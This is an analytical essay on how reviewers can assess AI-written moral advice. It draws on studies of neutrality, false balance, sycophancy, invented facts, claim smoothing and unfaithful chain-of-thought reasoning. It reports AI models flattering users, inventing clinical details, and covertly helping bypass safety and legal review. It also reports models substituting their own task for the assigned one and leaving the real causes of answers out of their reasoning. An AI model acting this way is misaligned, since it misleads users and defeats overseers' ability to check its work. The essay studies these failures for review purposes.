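The largest relevant study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measured approval by having 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The resulting dataset is called PARETO. The researchers chose issues that depend on values, so they asked about support for particular policies and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing.

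For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly worded, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each participant stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

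Participants' approval averaged about 0.75 for answers that argued for their own side and a little under 0.5 for answers that argued for the other. Balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. The liberal side gave higher approval to the default answers of every model except Grok. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 among people on the liberal side and 0.60 among people on the conservative side.

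Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer in two steps. They first discard any answer that another one beats, meaning that the other does better with one side and at least as well with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval:

gap = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

The first step prevents an answer from qualifying as neutral just because both sides find it equally mediocre. Grok's default answers averaged 0.60 overall with one side and 0.61 with the other, but the balanced answers did better with both. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60 percent of issues, and no other type was neutral on more than 15 percent.

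On average, participants' approval was less than 10 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their own side. The gap reached 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on cutting police funding. Fairness ratings were at most 2 percent lower, so people found an answer that agreed with them about as fair as a balanced one, but only the balanced answer seemed fair to both sides. An officer who opposes closure would probably notice a memo that argued only for closure, whereas a balanced memo may satisfy officers on both sides.

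People who liked balanced answers mostly praised their form. Among participants who rated one highly, 88 percent praised its respectful, neutral tone and 66 percent its balance, while 13 percent mentioned accuracy and 3 percent evidence. For default answers, 24 percent mentioned accuracy and 10 percent evidence. Short answers about values contain few facts to praise, which may explain part of the difference. But Stray and colleagues also cite research on news credibility in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness rise and fall together. A reader who finds a memo fair may therefore assume it is accurate.

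### Complaints of one-sidedness and of false balance

Stray and colleagues also analysed the comments of people who disliked an answer, defined as an average rating of 0.25 or less. A language model sorted the comments by type of complaint.

| Type of answer | Share of ratings that were dislikes | Dislikers who complained of one-sidedness | Dislikers who complained of false balance |
|---|---|---|---|
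| Default | 7% | 49% | 6% |
| Arguing for one side | 14% | 60% | 7% |
| Balanced | 4% | 45% | 10% |

People who disliked a balanced answer complained of one-sidedness more than four times as often as of false balance. If random assignment spread the answers evenly, about 3,700 participants rated a balanced answer, about 150 of them disliked it, and only about 15 complained of false balance.

The complaints are also an unreliable guide to the answers. Nearly half of those who disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided, although every balanced answer gave each side a paragraph. Stray and colleagues mention the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Another 7 percent of those who disliked a one-sided answer complained of false balance, although a one-sided answer could hardly contain it. One participant rejected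 a balanced answer on school vouchers because the other side was simply "wrong", which looks like a complaint of false balance but may only express disagreement.

These figures show what people object to, not what they fail to detect. Equal space was appropriate on most of these issues, so a participant who didn't complain of false balance had usually missed nothing. Measuring a miss rate would require giving reviewers a mix of properly balanced answers and answers that give equal space to unequal positions, and telling them to look for errors.

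### Experiments on expert agreement

Journalism research is more relevant because its experiments deliberately create false balance. These experiments have covered films, economics and climate science, so applying their results to moral advice is an inference.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants the information they needed to correct for false balance. In one experiment, 393 people each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 5 percent were uncertain and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read comments from two economists, one who agreed and one who disagreed.

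When the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided.

Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score out of 100. In one version, those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews gave good films an average of 84.0, compared with 88.9 among those who saw only the counts. The two groups' estimates for mediocre films were almost identical (53.5 and 53.8). The effects were modest, but they were largest in this version, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. Reading more closely may therefore not protect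 an officer from this effect.

Koehler suggests that people may forget that someone picked the dissenting comment because it dissented, that they may take two voices as a sign of an even split, or that the conflict may leave them with a general sense of doubt. His experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Stating plainly where the evidence lies can counter the effect of false balance. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp, arguments against the scientific consensus lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view was also presented and regardless of the expertise of the person arguing. When participants then read a statement of the weight of evidence, the drop disappeared and some estimates rose. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes such statements as a promising way for journalists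 to mention fringe views without making settled questions look controversial.

This seems to conflict with Koehler's result, where exact percentages did not fully cancel the effect. One explanation is that the climate statement told people something new. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that the public puts agreement among climate scientists at around 57 to 67 percent, when it is about 97 percent. Koehler's comparison group already had the true figures, so his participants had no misconception of this kind to correct. In the bus memo, it is safest to omit the company's baseless expectation. If the officer has to include it, the next sentence should give the timetable.

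### Hedging and neutral wording in models

Language models do not always resort to false balance when a user challenges settled facts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with users sceptical of science, and none conceded more to the sceptics' view. One, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often. Models may be more likely to hedge on sensitive subjects. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models avoided a direct yes or no mainly on abortion and LGBT rights. On other matters of opinion, they often picked arguments for one answer and ignored the opposing view.

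Abuse is a sensitive subject on which hedging could do serious harm. To study everyday advice, van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared four small models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. He measured how strongly the advice favoured leaving by counting words:

leave ratio = leaving words / (leaving words + staying words)

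Leaving words include "divorce" and "walk away", and staying words include "communicate" and "compromise". The ratio was 0.58 for the top comments and 0.20 to 0.40 for the models. On 153 posts where at least 70 percent of comments favoured leaving, it was 0.87 for the top comments and 0.34 to 0.57 for the models.

The models often recognised the harm, using terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did. But when a woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top comment called it abuse and told her to leave, while a model suggested an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel. One model urged people to consider their partner's perspective 10 times as often as commenters did, and another did so 32 times as often. A reviewer could easily mistake such advice for fairness to the absent partner.

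Honest uncertainty should shrink as cases become clearer, but van Nuenen reports that the gap between models and people was widest on the clearest cases. His figures support this less firmly than they seem to. The models' average was about half the commenters' both on all posts and on the 153 clear ones, so the models did respond to clarity, though from a much lower starting level. Choosing the clear posts by their comments also guaranteed a high human score.

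A better test used 891 posts that all four models had classified as harmful, so their advice on these posts can hardly reflect uncertainty about the harm. The commenters' ratio on these posts was 0.64 and the models' was 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the models on posts that none of them classified as harmful. The models' advice differed only a little between the two groups of posts, which suggests habitual hedging. The commenters may still have been wrong, because votes on the forum reward certainty and strangers who have heard one side of a story cannot tell whether leaving is possible. Larger models may also behave differently.

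Balanced wording also reveals little about what a model might do in another setting. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after it was trained to follow instructions and norms of behaviour. Given the opening "Abortion access in America should be", the model continued "a right, not a privilege" before this training. Afterwards, it called the topic complex and listed arguments for and against. The trained model's internal activity still contained a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic language. In earlier work, artificially strengthening that pattern had made the model reverse its stance on some issues. Tam found no lean in the trained model's ordinary answers, so the study gives no reason to distrust their wording. It suggests that training disconnected the partisan pattern from the output without removing it.

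A model that is neutral in one task may not be neutral in another. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas. The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but much less so when they judged two opposing answers side by side, a pattern the researchers call a "facade of neutrality". Some of the models may have preferred the better-written answer, since the instructions told them to consider accuracy and depth, and all five models are now old. Still, a council that asks one system for a balanced memo and then for a ranking of the options should not assume that the ranking will be neutral too.

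### Neutrality and the weaker party

Stray and colleagues regard balance on contested values as a virtue. No fact can settle such a dispute, and an AI that takes sides will lose the trust of people who disagree, who may then turn to a source that shares their views. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate one for each rival group. They cite John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, and John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. They don't want an AI that never changes anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade people.

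The opposing view is that neutrality can wrong the weaker party. Stray and colleagues discuss a criticism they attribute to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating people equally on paper in the face of oppression merely preserves the existing order. Even if a memo gives the 4,000 daytime riders and the night riders a paragraph each, councillors who want to be re-elected still have more reason to remember the paragraph about the daytime riders.

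Stray and colleagues give three replies. First, weaker groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives the smaller side as much weight as the larger. Second, favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source. Third, people often disagree about which side has more power. Stray and colleagues accept that some situations may call for giving one side's approval more weight.

The reply about minorities is good if the night riders count as a side, because the approval of 150 people then matters as much as that of 4,000. But the rule that Stray and colleagues suggest for choosing sides might not count them as one. If an answer has room for k sides, the rule guarantees one to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, so with two sides a group needs half. The night riders are 3.6 percent of the 4,150 affected riders. Unless other people shared their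 view, the memo would need room for 28 sides before the rule guaranteed them one.

A memo can be neutral about values and still be specific about facts. It can leave open whether the council should save as many minutes as possible while stating that each night rider would lose 70 minutes. This avoids presenting the night riders' loss as disputed, but it doesn't tell the officer which moral positions deserve a paragraph. Stray and colleagues would exclude some, such as incitement to violence, and acknowledge that people may dispute what counts as a side. Somebody has to make a moral judgement about which positions to include before balancing them.

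## False factual premises

A memo can weigh every serious moral position fairly and still recommend the wrong thing because one of its facts is false. Suppose the bus memo says that each night rider would lose 70 minutes, but the railway has retimed the next train home, so the true loss is 100. The 150 night riders would then lose 15,000 minutes, more than the 12,000 that the daytime riders would gain. A system that counts every minute equally should therefore recommend keeping the route. An officer who checked only the memo's values and logic would have approved it, because both were sound.

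Smaller errors can be harmless. If the true loss were 75 minutes, less than the 80 that would produce a tie, the memo's figure would be false but its recommendation would still be the one its values support. But a 15 percent error in the wrong direction reverses the recommendation, whether the error is in the night riders' loss, the daytime riders' saving or the size of either group.

### Four kinds of false premise

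False premises arise in different ways, and a reviewer needs different things to expose them. In each of these examples, the argument for closure depends heavily on one claim.

| Kind | Example in a bus memo | What the claim does to the verdict | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "In a survey, 80 percent of night riders said they could drive instead." Nobody held a survey | Hardly anyone seems to lose an hour | A request for the survey |
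| Uncertain claim stated as certain | "Volunteers will drive the hospital staff home." A charity has only offered to look into it | The strongest objection disappears | The charity's letter |
| One party's account taken as true | "Passengers regularly attack drivers on this route." The bus company, which wants to close it, told the system so | Closure becomes a way to protect workers | The drivers, or police records |
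| True figure that measures the wrong thing | "The night service has drawn only two complaints in five years" | Few people seem to care about the bus | Someone who asks what complaints measure |

The complaints figure is correct, but it can lead readers to the false premise that few people would miss the bus. People complain about a service they dislike, and the night riders may have had no reason to complain until the council proposed to end theirs.

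### Invented facts in medical notes

A doctor cannot physically examine a patient over the telephone, so any examination recorded in the notes of a telephone consultation must be invented. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the scribes produced such notes, for ten consultations in total. In one, the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they give a count rather than a rate.

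Another invented detail could have done more harm. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which might lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

A model searched the 565 notes for these errors in twelve passes and proposed 5,898 that it rated important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The remaining 618 findings, some of them duplicates, came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. The share was 24.8 percent after excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented.

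That headline figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, the panel found errors in 27.8 percent. When one of the same models applied the standard of an informal read before signing, it found something to correct in 96.5 percent. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 they saw. But the two also upheld all 13 rejected findings that were mixed in, so either the panel rejected valid findings or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

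The panel upheld 24.6 percent of alleged fabrications but only 4.5 percent of allegations that a note had presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. A reviewer can check an alleged fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge how much doubt the note should have kept to decide whether it overstated a plan or possibility. The difference between types of error shrank under the lenient standard, so it partly reflects the instruction that the models refute any allegation they could.

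The census does not measure how many errors a clinician would catch before signing. The doctor who made the telephone call is well placed to notice that the note describes an examination that never took place, but a colleague who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt it.

### Uncertain claims stated as certain

AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, often make the evidence sound firmer than it is. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They extracted the main conclusions from each report and had one agent search the cited documents for support while another searched for limits and contradictions. An LLM judge then scored how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence. It rated at least 22 percent of the conclusions as materially overstated for each of the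 seven systems on each of the four question sets. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was between 85 and 93 percent. When the judge found overstatement, a human annotator agreed only 62 percent of the time, so the true shares may be lower.

In the bus memo, smoothing could turn a trial that sped up buses in one suburb into a claim about the whole town. It could also add up the savings from two measures that each saved a minute, although nobody has tried them together. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the question was which of two options was better, since that question presupposes a winner. Many requests for moral advice take that form.

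The agents overstate conclusions partly because they seldom read what they cite. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet. Either step alone helped much less.

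Models also give firm answers when they lack essential facts. *LexPilot* (2026) tested three models on legal questions from laypeople who had left out details needed to predict the outcome. The models pointed out the missing details in only 4.2 to 7.3 percent of cases and predicted a verdict in 34.4 to 41.3 percent.

People state uncertain claims as fact too. In their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues also checked notes written by clinicians and found one that recorded a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. An officer used to such writing from colleagues may not find it odd in a memo.

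### When the system has heard only one side

Suppose a woman tells an AI system that her brother emptied their mother's bank account, and asks whether to cut him out of her life. If their mother let him spend the money on her care, the right advice is quite different. The system cannot ask him, and anyone reviewing its reply sees only the sister's version.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to check about 38,000 conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The grader found it in 9 percent of all the conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing, on the user's word alone, that the other person was in the wrong. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against the model's answer and 9 percent when they did not. Anthropic was grading its own models, and the figures include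 other kinds of sycophancy, such as flattery about a user's writing.

Legal cases are a better test because a court has heard both sides. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recorded the facts of 461 Chinese and American cases twice, as the client believed them and as the court record had them. About 69 percent of the facts were in dispute. A simulated client told only their own version, and a model playing the lawyer could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a memo. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, covered 84 percent of the facts but handled only 58 percent correctly in light of the court record. It also asked only 58 percent of the questions that legal experts thought necessary.

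In one of these memos, about a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 percent of the facts and the conversation supported every claim it made, but it handled only 10 percent of the facts correctly. It had adopted the client's theory that the employer underpaid his wages, without first asking whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus. A reviewer could easily have missed this error, because it was already in the client's story and comparing the memo with the conversation would not have revealed it.

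The models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with clients who argued. Clients who argue can give the model more information to test while also putting more pressure on it to agree, so this result need not contradict Anthropic's finding that pushback makes sycophancy more likely. Reviewers should perhaps worry most about quiet clients, whose conversations contain no sign of a dispute. When one such client gave evasive answers about an online report, Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with a stronger case than the client had described.

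How models interpret a story also depends on who tells it. In *What Did They Mean* (2026), models often agreed with users who described an ambiguous social situation in the first person, but they more often reinterpreted or reversed the same kind of story when it was told in the third person. Only 9 of 72 replies left the situation ambiguous, so changing the narrator mostly replaced one unsupported account with another.

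Newer models seem to question users more. Anthropic tested models by continuing real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and found half as much sycophancy about relationships in Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. But more doubt is not always better, as van Nuenen's example of the controlling partner shows.

A system can help a user without assuming that the user's claims are true. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) built pairs of replies that both completed the user's request, but only one reply in each pair relied on a claim the assistant could not verify. The sister could get advice on how to ask for the bank statements and what to do if they confirm her suspicion.

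Reviewers can test whether a model sides with whoever tells the story by giving it the other party's account. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes, each told from both sides with the same facts, and measures whether the model favours "You" or "Them". If the model favours the narrator both times, it has sided with both opponents on the same facts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a similar test in which a model clears both parties of blame, but this is weaker evidence because sometimes neither party is at fault. The test can show that the verdict depends on who is asking, but the reviewer still doesn't know what happened.

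### True figures that measure the wrong thing

Research on this kind of error is scarce, and the closest evidence concerns outdated data. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) asked clinical staff at a London hospital to compare summaries with the records that patients had entered in an app. The staff mostly gave high ratings, but summaries with seemingly outdated data got some of the lowest, at 2.5 to 3 out of 5. The summaries did not make clear what period their data covered, and even an accurate temperature reading may be of no use two months later.

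These clinicians knew that a patient's condition changes and had the dated records in front of them. An officer who checks the council's log will find exactly two complaints. Checking the source would expose an invented number, but it won't show that an accurate number is misleading. To catch the error, the officer has to recognize that the council needs to know how much people would lose without the bus, and that the number of complaints doesn't measure this.

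### Why reviewers accept the facts

A reviewer judging the ethics of a memo may not think that checking its timetable is part of the job. Textbook dilemmas encourage this habit by stipulating the facts. For example, readers of the trolley problem are expected to accept that there are five people on the track. The reviewer may also assume that someone else has checked the memo's numbers.

Checking facts is also slow. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles with software designed to help them, and reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes. At that pace, checking a memo with 20 factual claims would take 80 minutes.

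Most people who use AI answers check much less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1 percent of visits to a page with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. These were ordinary searches, perhaps often trivial ones. But when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), even the system with the most engagement had a click rate of only about 12 percent. The students mostly reported high satisfaction with the answers.

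Readers do not seem to click on sources more often when an answer is worse. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports an average click rate of 5.5 percent for a tool's better reports and 3.8 percent for its worse ones, as rated by an LLM judge. Readers may click because a source looks interesting rather than because they doubt the report, so these low rates could overstate how often they check.

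Users express more doubt in conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from chatbots. In 28.7 percent of them, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it. That figure includes users who only asked "Are you sure?", even though any reassurance then came from the system that made the claim. It leaves out users who looked the answer up elsewhere and carried on.

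Many of these users had no source to open. About 32 percent of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3 percent contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, but after a correction for its errors, the appeals still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. A memo that mentions "official passenger data" without a link would fit this pattern.

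### When people notice a false fact

Reviewers are more likely to catch a false fact when they know the subject, have a source at hand, or find the claim surprising. Expertise alone may not be enough. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Invented citation details were pervasive, but the experts rarely caught them except by chance, as when one noticed errors in their own name. Once they had a list of error types to look for, invented content was among the errors they identified most often. The officer might also catch more false facts if the instructions included "check the travel times" as well as "consider the ethics".

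Surprise helps reviewers catch a falsehood only when it looks wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58 percent of the users who had come across false AI content said they recognised it mainly by its poor quality. A few relied on intuition or common sense. These users could report only the errors they had noticed, and a well-written memo that gives a plausible figure of 70 minutes offers neither kind of cue. People may also use mundane invented facts without suspicion. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about legal help from AI, describes a user who nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because the system had made up an address.

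Automated checks can detect false answers much better with access to a source. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a detector given profiles of the scientists in question scored 0.81 at telling false answers from true ones, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors without the profiles scored between 0.53 and 0.66. But on a subset of questions whose component facts the model had already learned, the best detector without profiles did about as well as the one with them.

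None of these studies involved reviewing moral advice, and none measured how often reviewers miss a false premise when they are concentrating on the ethics. The miss rate could well be higher than in a fact-checking task, because the instructions direct reviewers' attention to the ethics rather than the facts.

### Whether a false fact is a moral error

Someone could object that using the retimed train's old time is a factual error that has nothing to do with ethics, because the system weighed the interests properly on the figures it had. A person who relies in good faith on an old timetable makes a mistake but does nothing immoral.

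This is a good point about blame, but the officer is not deciding whether to blame the system. The night riders lose their bus whether the memo undervalues their time or gets the timetable wrong, and either defect makes the advice worse. The objection is dangerous if it leads the council to separate factual and ethical review. A transport planner who corrects 70 minutes to 100 may not realise that this reverses the recommendation, and an ethicist who takes the 70 minutes as given won't realise it either. Someone has to work out which facts the recommendation depends on and pass them to a person who has the sources.

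When a fact is invented, the rest of the job is clerical, since anyone can ask for the survey and find that it doesn't exist. An account from one party takes more work to check, because there may be no document to consult and the reviewer may have to speak to the other side. The police records might settle whether passengers attack drivers, but perhaps only the brother can explain the withdrawals.

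Factual and moral review can't be fully separated for the other two kinds. Whether the charity's offer is certain enough to rely on depends partly on what happens if it falls through. The council should want firmer evidence before it risks leaving nurses outside a locked station at two in the morning than before it promises a three-minute saving. Choosing a measure also involves a moral judgement. A planner can confirm the number of complaints, but whether the council should care about complaints, journeys or the hardship of having no other way home depends partly on what it owes its residents.

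The memo could make the handover easier by giving the source of each important figure and the value at which the recommendation would change. The entry for the night riders' loss would read "70 minutes, from the March timetable; above 80, keep the route". A clerk reading it would know what to look up and how large an error would change the recommendation.

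## Reasons that do not support the verdict

Giving the source of every important figure helps the officer only if the recommendation depends on those figures. Suppose the system writes another memo about the night bus:

> Last year the council closed two bus routes because each cost it more than £5 a journey. The night route costs £6 a journey. Fairness requires the same limit for everyone, so the council should close it.

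Suppose also that the system had read a budget note with a request for savings, and that the note would have led it to recommend closure whatever the council had done last year. The system does not mention the note in the memo. Its appeal to fairness is a rationalization, because it presents fairness as the reason for the verdict when fairness did not produce it.

### How rationalization differs from a bad argument or a lie

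A careful reader can catch an invalid argument from the text alone. If a memo gives reasons to keep the night bus and then recommends closing it, the reader can see the error without knowing anything about the system. The fairness memo has no such error. Its facts are true, its principle is respectable, and its conclusion follows from them.

A deceiver knows the real reason and hides it, whereas people can rationalize sincerely. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes people who act, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often end up holding them. Whether a language model can intend to deceive is disputed, but the officer doesn't need to settle that to establish that the stated reason differs from the real cause.

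A reason that someone finds after reaching a verdict can still be good and honestly offered. If the memo had said that a budget note prompted the recommendation and that fairness also supports it, the councillors could have judged both reasons. The fairness argument becomes a rationalization when the memo presents it as what led to the recommendation.

Cushman's definition covers only actions that someone has already taken. In a commentary published with the article, the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that the typical case is not so limited. Their example is Dana, whose newsagent hands her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper, then keeps the money, though she would think it plainly wrong if another customer did so. Self-interest drives her search for reasons but is not among the reasons she finds. Their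 account fits a memo better, because the system supplies its reasons before the council acts.

Reading more carefully will not expose a rationalization of this kind, because a system that really did follow the £5 limit could have written the same three sentences. A reviewer who sees only the text will therefore flag honest and rationalized memos at the same rate. For example, a reviewer who flags 10 percent of the honest memos will also flag 10 percent of the rationalized ones and miss the other 90 percent.

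### Three tests

The officer can learn more by changing the fact behind the stated reason and running the system again. The officer tells the system that the council kept the two expensive routes last year, and leaves everything else the same. Fairness now gives no reason to close the night route and perhaps a reason to keep it. If the system still recommends closure, something other than fairness was enough to produce the verdict. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a general form of this test, in which the factors presented as decisive in the written reasoning are changed to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

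People can pass the same test. In another commentary on Cushman's article, the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer describe interviews about pushing one person to his death to save five. In the first study, 81 percent of participants called this wrong, and nearly half of them pointed out that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that the victim had tried to kill the five, only 27 percent called pushing him wrong.

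A second test is to change a detail that should not matter if the stated reason is the real one. The fairness argument does not depend on the council's finances, so the officer can replace the request for savings with a note reporting a surplus. If the recommendation changes, the budget influenced it. Some details, such as the party of the councillor who is asking, should not matter whatever the stated reason. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

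The third test compares the stated principle with the action chosen. The officer may not need to rerun anything to apply it. Suppose the system had earlier recommended keeping a bus to the business park that costs £7 a journey, when a contract meant that closing it would save nothing. A £5 limit for everyone would have closed that route too. There may be a good reason for the exception, but according to the memo about the night bus, the limit has no exceptions.

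Changing only the stated reason can produce a false alarm, because a verdict may have two causes that are each sufficient. Four versions of the request separate the possibilities:

| What the officer tells the system | Only fairness matters | Only the budget matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council closed the two routes, needs savings | Close | Close | Close | Close |
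| Council kept the two routes, needs savings | Keep | Close | Close | Keep |
| Council closed the two routes, has a surplus | Close | Keep | Close | Keep |
| Council kept the two routes, has a surplus | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The top row shows the original request, for which every kind of system gives the same answer. The memo is a complete rationalization only if the budget alone matters. If either reason is enough by itself, fairness is a genuine reason, and the memo's fault is that it leaves out the budget.

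Comparing a single run of each version is unreliable because responses vary by chance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a Google model misdescribed what a short program does in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. Their evaluation counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points. By that standard, an officer has not found the cause if recommendations of closure fall from nine out of ten to seven out of ten after an edit.

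### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reviewer might hope to find the budget note there. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Most tests of faithfulness use questions with known answers instead of moral problems, so applying their results to moral advice is an inference.

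One common experiment changes an irrelevant feature of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36 percent. The written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option the model had picked. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which researchers put a hint in the prompt. Models often answered in line with the hint without mentioning it.

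*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains these cases as rationalizations, in which information from the prompt reaches the answer without passing through the written steps, as it would in faithful reasoning. The steps may match the answer perfectly while contributing nothing to it. Researchers can check for this by altering the steps, because the answer should change if the model needed them.

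Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task can't be done without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and another that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs written steps to do a long multiplication, but it can answer "Close the route" immediately, so its reasoning for moral recommendations may be among the least trustworthy. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of task directly.

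Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexplained behaviour in ordinary conversations and simulated agent tasks instead of planting hints. In one investigation, a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The cause was an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", which looks so harmless that few reviewers would suspect it. In models that reason before answering, the researchers found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, which was sometimes unfaithful.

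In another test, an AI tried to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools it was given for reading the model's internal activity did better than reading the transcript alone. The tools often picked up both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the detail caused the behaviour. For now, rerunning the system with a changed prompt seems more dependable, and a full automated investigation of one behaviour cost only a dollar or two.

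Even reasoning that did produce the output can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what the model was supposed to do. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1 percent of the traces from a Claude model, the model argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, then departed from it in the output. GPT-4o more often departed from the document without mentioning this in its reasoning. The Claude traces look responsible, and concern about misinformation may have caused the departures, but the model had replaced the assigned task with another. If the officer asked for a faithful summary of the night riders' petition and got a corrected version, a reviewer would need to see the original request to notice.

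### Mature moral language and the chosen action

Fluent moral language can make a memo look well reasoned even if the words have little to do with the case. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a life. They posed each dilemma in three ways and collected more than 600 responses. LLM judges then classified the reasoning on a scale devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Its two lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle two concern social expectations and rules, and the highest two concern abstract principles such as human rights.

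The judges placed 86 percent of the responses in the highest two stages, compared with about 20 percent of people, according to the paper. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher, or to think step by step, had no significant effect. An officer who reads about dignity and fairness in a memo therefore learns little about how the system handled that case, because the system would probably have used such language in any other.

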